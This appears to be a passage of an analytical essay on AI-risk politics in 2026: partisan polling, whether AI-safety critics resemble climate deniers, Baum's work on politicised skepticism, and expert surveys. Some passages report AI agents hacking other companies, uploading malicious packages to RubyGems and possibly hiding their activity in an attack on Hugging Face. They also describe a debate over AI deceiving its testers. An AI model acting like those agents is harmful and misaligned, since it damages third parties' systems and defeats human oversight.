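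Party cues can also divide people over a policy even when they agree about the problem. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman found in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018) that most Republicans accepted that the climate was changing, but that both Republicans and Democrats judged a climate proposal largely by which party supported it.

Opinion on AI already has some of this pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, in which Republicans and Democrats differed more over regulation than over what AI would do. The gap showed some signs of narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans favoured government regulation. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found a similar pattern among the public. The parties were seven points apart on whether AI would do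 more harm than good, but 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it.

An experiment could measure the effect of the rhetoric directly. Researchers might show one group of voters a warning from Hubinger, a second group the same warning followed by Trump's "hoax" post, and a third group an article that called Hubinger a "doomer", then ask all three about a safety law. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either the comparison with climate change or the "doomer" label in this way. Such an experiment would also measure only the response to a single message, whereas Republicans and Democrats drifted apart on climate change over a decade of hearing the same messages.

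### Why AI may be different

Voters can't agree which party to trust on AI, whereas in the climate dispute they could soon tell which party was worried. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Labow's figures are 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% for neither. A party's position on AI is a less useful cue to voters who don't think either party knows what it is doing.

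Republican leaders have also contradicted one another. Trump spoke of a hoax, while Cruz was openly frightened and Bannon wanted to ban superintelligence. A Republican who fears AI can therefore find a prominent conservative who agrees.

People also experience AI's effects directly, at work and in their electricity bills. Posts on Truth Social are unlikely to reassure workers who expect to lose their jobs to it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving lorries running up and down the interstate day and night. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, a larger share than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration.

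Data centres are the clearest case. In March, Quinnipiac found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, with majorities against it in every group. Among opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. By October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, according to ABC News. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans supported legal limits, compared with 69% of Democrats.

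This opposition is a poor guide to views on extinction. Someone can object to a noisy building near their home and still think superintelligence is nonsense. Worry about AI may also be too shallow to affect many votes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI isn't most Americans' top concern, according to 商傳媒. In a conversation reported by the online magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the public care more about AI, and worried that the answer was "a crisis". In a late September poll, 71% of respondents said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but they could still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

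Lightly held opinions are easier to change, and the argument about China seems better suited to changing them than the charge of a hoax. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But when Politico asked in September whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, Americans were split, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead. The wording explains some of the difference, since "careful" sounds better than "behind". It also shows that opponents of AI rules don't have to deny the danger to a Republican who is worried about AI if they can persuade that voter that China would be more dangerous.

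## Is it fair to compare critics of AI safety with climate deniers?

Trump likened people who fear AI to people who fear climate change to dismiss both. Some people who take AI's dangers seriously instead compare those who doubt the dangers to climate deniers. On 14 September 2026, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, the left-wing magazine The Nation published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

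Calling someone a denier implies that the evidence is overwhelming and that the person has some other motive for rejecting it. Both apply to some opponents of climate policy. Whether they apply to someone who doubts the dangers of AI depends on the person and what exactly they doubt.

### Baum's warning in 2018

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American research group, had worked on both climate change and AI. In 2018 he asked whether companies and their allies could use doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises his paper on the question.

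Baum distinguished two kinds of doubt by their purpose. People express intellectual skepticism to understand a question better, and they voice politicised skepticism in public to achieve something else, such as defeating a law. One person can have both motives, and politicised doubts can be correct. Baum acknowledged that superintelligence might never be built or might be harmless, and that regulation might do more harm than good.

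His main precedent was the "tobacco strategy". In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research on the dangers of smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). "More research is needed" is true of almost any scientific question, so it is hard to rebut. The companies only had to convince legislators and smokers, not scientists, that the science was unsettled, and each year of delay gave them another year of sales. Teagarden's summary of *Merchants of Doubt* (2018) lists later disputes of the same kind, including the ones over acid rain and the ozone hole.

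Baum found little of this in the superintelligence debate. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and much of the argument took place in scholarly journals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni did quote someone comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but later apologised for the personal attack.

Baum did see hints of politicised skepticism. Some academics feared that wild predictions would end in disappointment and lost funding, as had happened in Britain after a critical report in 1973. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had played down the danger. This may have been their honest opinion, but it also suited their businesses.

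### How his conditions look in 2026

Baum wrote in his *October Newsletter* that there could be much more politicised skepticism, "especially if government regulation becomes a serious prospect". Regulation is now a serious prospect, since California has passed a safety law and Amodei has outlined a federal one. Baum also thought that AI companies could afford campaigns as large as the tobacco industry's, and that technology entrepreneurs, though mostly liberal, tended to oppose regulation. The industry-backed political network Leading the Future fits both expectations.

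*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a campaign. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack surged just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, industry-backed political groups or people connected with them.

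Johnston searched for accounts promoting the backlash, so the analysis can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety comes from the industry. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to it, and a few were on the left. The surge is also weak evidence of coordination, because people with similar investments and opinions would react to the same news at the same time. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

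One difference between the attacks Johnston describes and the tobacco strategy is that the cigarette companies asked for more research, while most of these posts were about the people giving the warnings or the laws they wanted. Coan and colleagues found a similar emphasis among conservative think tanks in the later years of the climate dispute. An apology like Etzioni's in 2018 would seem out of place among the posts Johnston describes.

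Baum's expectations about experts were less accurate. He pointed out that the people who know most about AI risk are often those building AI, as if tobacco growers had been the main researchers on lung cancer. He expected their jobs to make many of them persuasive skeptics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked for ways to slow development.

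Baum also worried that companies such as Facebook and Google could use their own platforms to spread doubt, but there is little sign that this has happened. Much of the September backlash appeared on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed a slower pace.

His last concern was that disputes about a technology that doesn't yet exist are hard to settle, so doubt about it could last a long time. This is still true of superintelligence, but less true of how current AI agents behave.

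### What the comparison gets right

Superintelligence skepticism is more political than it was in 2018. Some of the people spreading doubt would profit from weaker rules, and they often attack the motives of those who disagree. Some also demand a level of certainty that nobody could provide in time, because the only conclusive proof that a superintelligent system would kill everyone is a system that does it.

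*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many arguments for waiting to work on AI safety. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for example, compared designing safeguards for AI that doesn't exist to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The paper answers that safety research may take longer than building the AI. If a superintelligent system is eight years away and learning to control it takes ten years, researchers who start now will finish two years late, while those who wait for the system will finish ten years late. Littman could reply that work done too early may be useless, which is a real disagreement about research and doesn't suggest bad faith.

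Futrelle thinks that after the incidents of 2026 there is no longer a case for waiting. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI's agents also reached RubyGems, a library of shared code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

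These incidents disprove the claim that AI agents do not break into other people's computers. They leave more room for doubt about the risk of human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an informed judgement, but another expert could look at the same logs and disagree.

### Where the evidence differs

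Climate scientists have measured the carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and they can demonstrate the basic physics of greenhouse gases in a laboratory. Baum saw reason to expect less agreement about AI, since no comparably simple theory explains intelligence. The IPCC also has a formal procedure for stating what is known. Scientists assess the published research, outside experts review their drafts, and governments approve the summary line by line. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet.

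AI's nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments nominate advisers but don't approve its text line by line. The first edition, in January 2025, said that experts disagreed widely about the loss of control over AI: some considered it implausible and others likely. People who doubt that AI will escape human control can therefore cite the leading scientific assessment, unlike people who deny human-caused warming.

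Surveys of AI researchers also show disagreement, though the results depend heavily on the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a journal to take a survey, and 2,778 responded. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of human power.

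Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace responds that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

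In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking researchers for a probability hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024, they instead used an open question, asking researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often.

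This survey had problems too. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited, the rate AI Impacts gives.

The two results are compatible. A homeowner may think there is a 5% chance of a serious fire and still worry most about the mortgage. The headline of Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is wrong, because the other 97% named a different main worry and may also have feared an apocalypse.

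Two newer studies suggest that concern is widespread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

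Even experts who expect superintelligence disagree about how it would go wrong. Baum's companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), describes one such dispute. Bostrom feared that an AI would learn to deceive its testers before they discovered it was unsafe, while Ben Goertzel expected it to reveal its faults earlier, when people could still correct them. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both views. The agents left tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing, as Goertzel might have expected, but Cotra fears that future swarms will be better at hiding their activity.

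Given this disagreement, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% is within the range of expert opinion. The comparison with climate denial fits much better when someone says that no serious researcher is worried, or that the whole danger is a hoax, because the surveys contradict those claims.

### When the industry gives the warnings

Tobacco and oil companies played down the dangers of their products. The heads of the leading AI companies have done almost the reverse by warning about the dangers of theirs. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, thinks these warnings serve the same purpose as the doubts tobacco companies raised about the dangers of smoking.

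Kayser-Bril argues that talk of future extinction distracts politicians from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a pause on training new models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused training. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, a few seconds later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning this at a secret meeting.

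Baum had similarly thought that AI companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, as polluters advertise their care for the environment. But the AI Act fits Kayser-Bril's argument poorly, because fear of advanced AI seems to have added to companies' duties. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept rules against discriminatory uses of AI and also required the makers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks.

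Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, rejects the idea of a corporate plot. He points out that Amodei was already discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology. Many academics with no company ties are worried too. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument, because a sincere warning can still distract legislators.

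The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Kayser-Bril. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, though he thinks its leaders now believe it. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. She has a point, since an engineer who trains language models may know little about how a government or a criminal gang will use them. But whether people can reliably control an AI system is partly an engineering question, on which the builders' opinions deserve more weight.

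The comparison with climate deniers fits critics such as AlgorithmWatch poorly. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol generally wanted fewer rules, while AlgorithmWatch wants stronger rules on the AI systems that people already use. Its position paper objects to the assumption that technology must progress towards superintelligence, and says the groups who hold it receive outsized resources. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which dangers governments should deal with first. A legislator could address both sets of concerns by requiring companies to test models for discrimination and for the ability to hack.

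### The word "denialist"

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish AI risk denialism, which dismisses the danger, from AI risk skepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. The distinction is useful, but they blur it by also describing denialists as people who think AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. Many AI researchers think something close to that. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% said the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them.

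Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also classify the doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubts are mistaken. Weiss-Blatt's definition of a doomer had the same flaw.

The lawyer Richard Stevens objected to the label in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters in January 2026. He was answering Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who had written that society was in denial because people feared losing their intellectual superiority to machines. Stevens noticed that Rosenberg had moved from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a psychological reaction to bad news. Readers who think a critic is in denial have little reason to listen to the critic's arguments. Stevens called this "poisoning the well".

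Rosenberg was writing about people who doubt what AI can do, such as those who say its rapid progress is ending. That forecast has turned out badly, but making a bad forecast is different from rejecting an established fact. Stevens belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, an alternative to evolution that biologists reject. He therefore has his own reasons to dislike the word "denialist", but dismissing his argument because of his employer would be another way of poisoning the well.

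The case of the psychologist Steven Pinker shows how easily the label can be misapplied. Baum noted in 2018 that some observers had likened Pinker's skepticism to the political kind, but Baum knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives. Pinker had mistakenly written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects. One survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, his own university. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026). Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), starting with a detailed scenario of human extinction that Alexander had helped to write.

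### Telling honest doubt from a campaign

The historian Naomi Oreskes discusses how to recognise manufactured uncertainty in Center for Humane Technology's *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of its podcast. Outsiders can rarely observe a motive, but they can ask several questions about what a doubter says and does:

1. What exactly does the person doubt? "Superintelligence is more than ten years away" is a claim that events can refute. "It's all hype" is too vague to test.

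2. What evidence would change their mind? Someone who said in 2023 that AI agents would never attack computers without instructions should have changed their view by now. If they have moved to a new objection without admitting the mistake, the evidence may never have mattered to them.

3. Do they demand equal proof from both sides? A critic who wants proof that AI is dangerous, but needs none that a safety law would hand victory to China, is applying two standards.

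4. Do they answer the argument or attack the person? Anyone may lose their temper once. Hundreds of posts about Coxon's friends and donors, with nothing about how Anthropic tests its models, look more like a campaign.

5. Who pays, and do they say so? Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?* gives the example of Citizens for Fire Safety, which sounds like a neighbourhood group but was partly funded by chemical and tobacco companies.

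6. Do they say the same thing in private? This is the best test, but it usually takes a leak or a lawsuit to apply it.

The same questions apply to people who warn about AI. Amodei's warning about an internet-wide botnet does well on the first question, because anyone can check it by September 2027. He does less well on the third if he asks critics to prove that a slowdown would do harm but offers little proof that it would work.

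Pinker's long article responds to a named forecast and gives reasons, so it looks much more like honest doubt than Trump's posts, which accuse unnamed people of a conspiracy and don't discuss any AI system. Whether critics are honest doesn't settle whether they are right about the danger.
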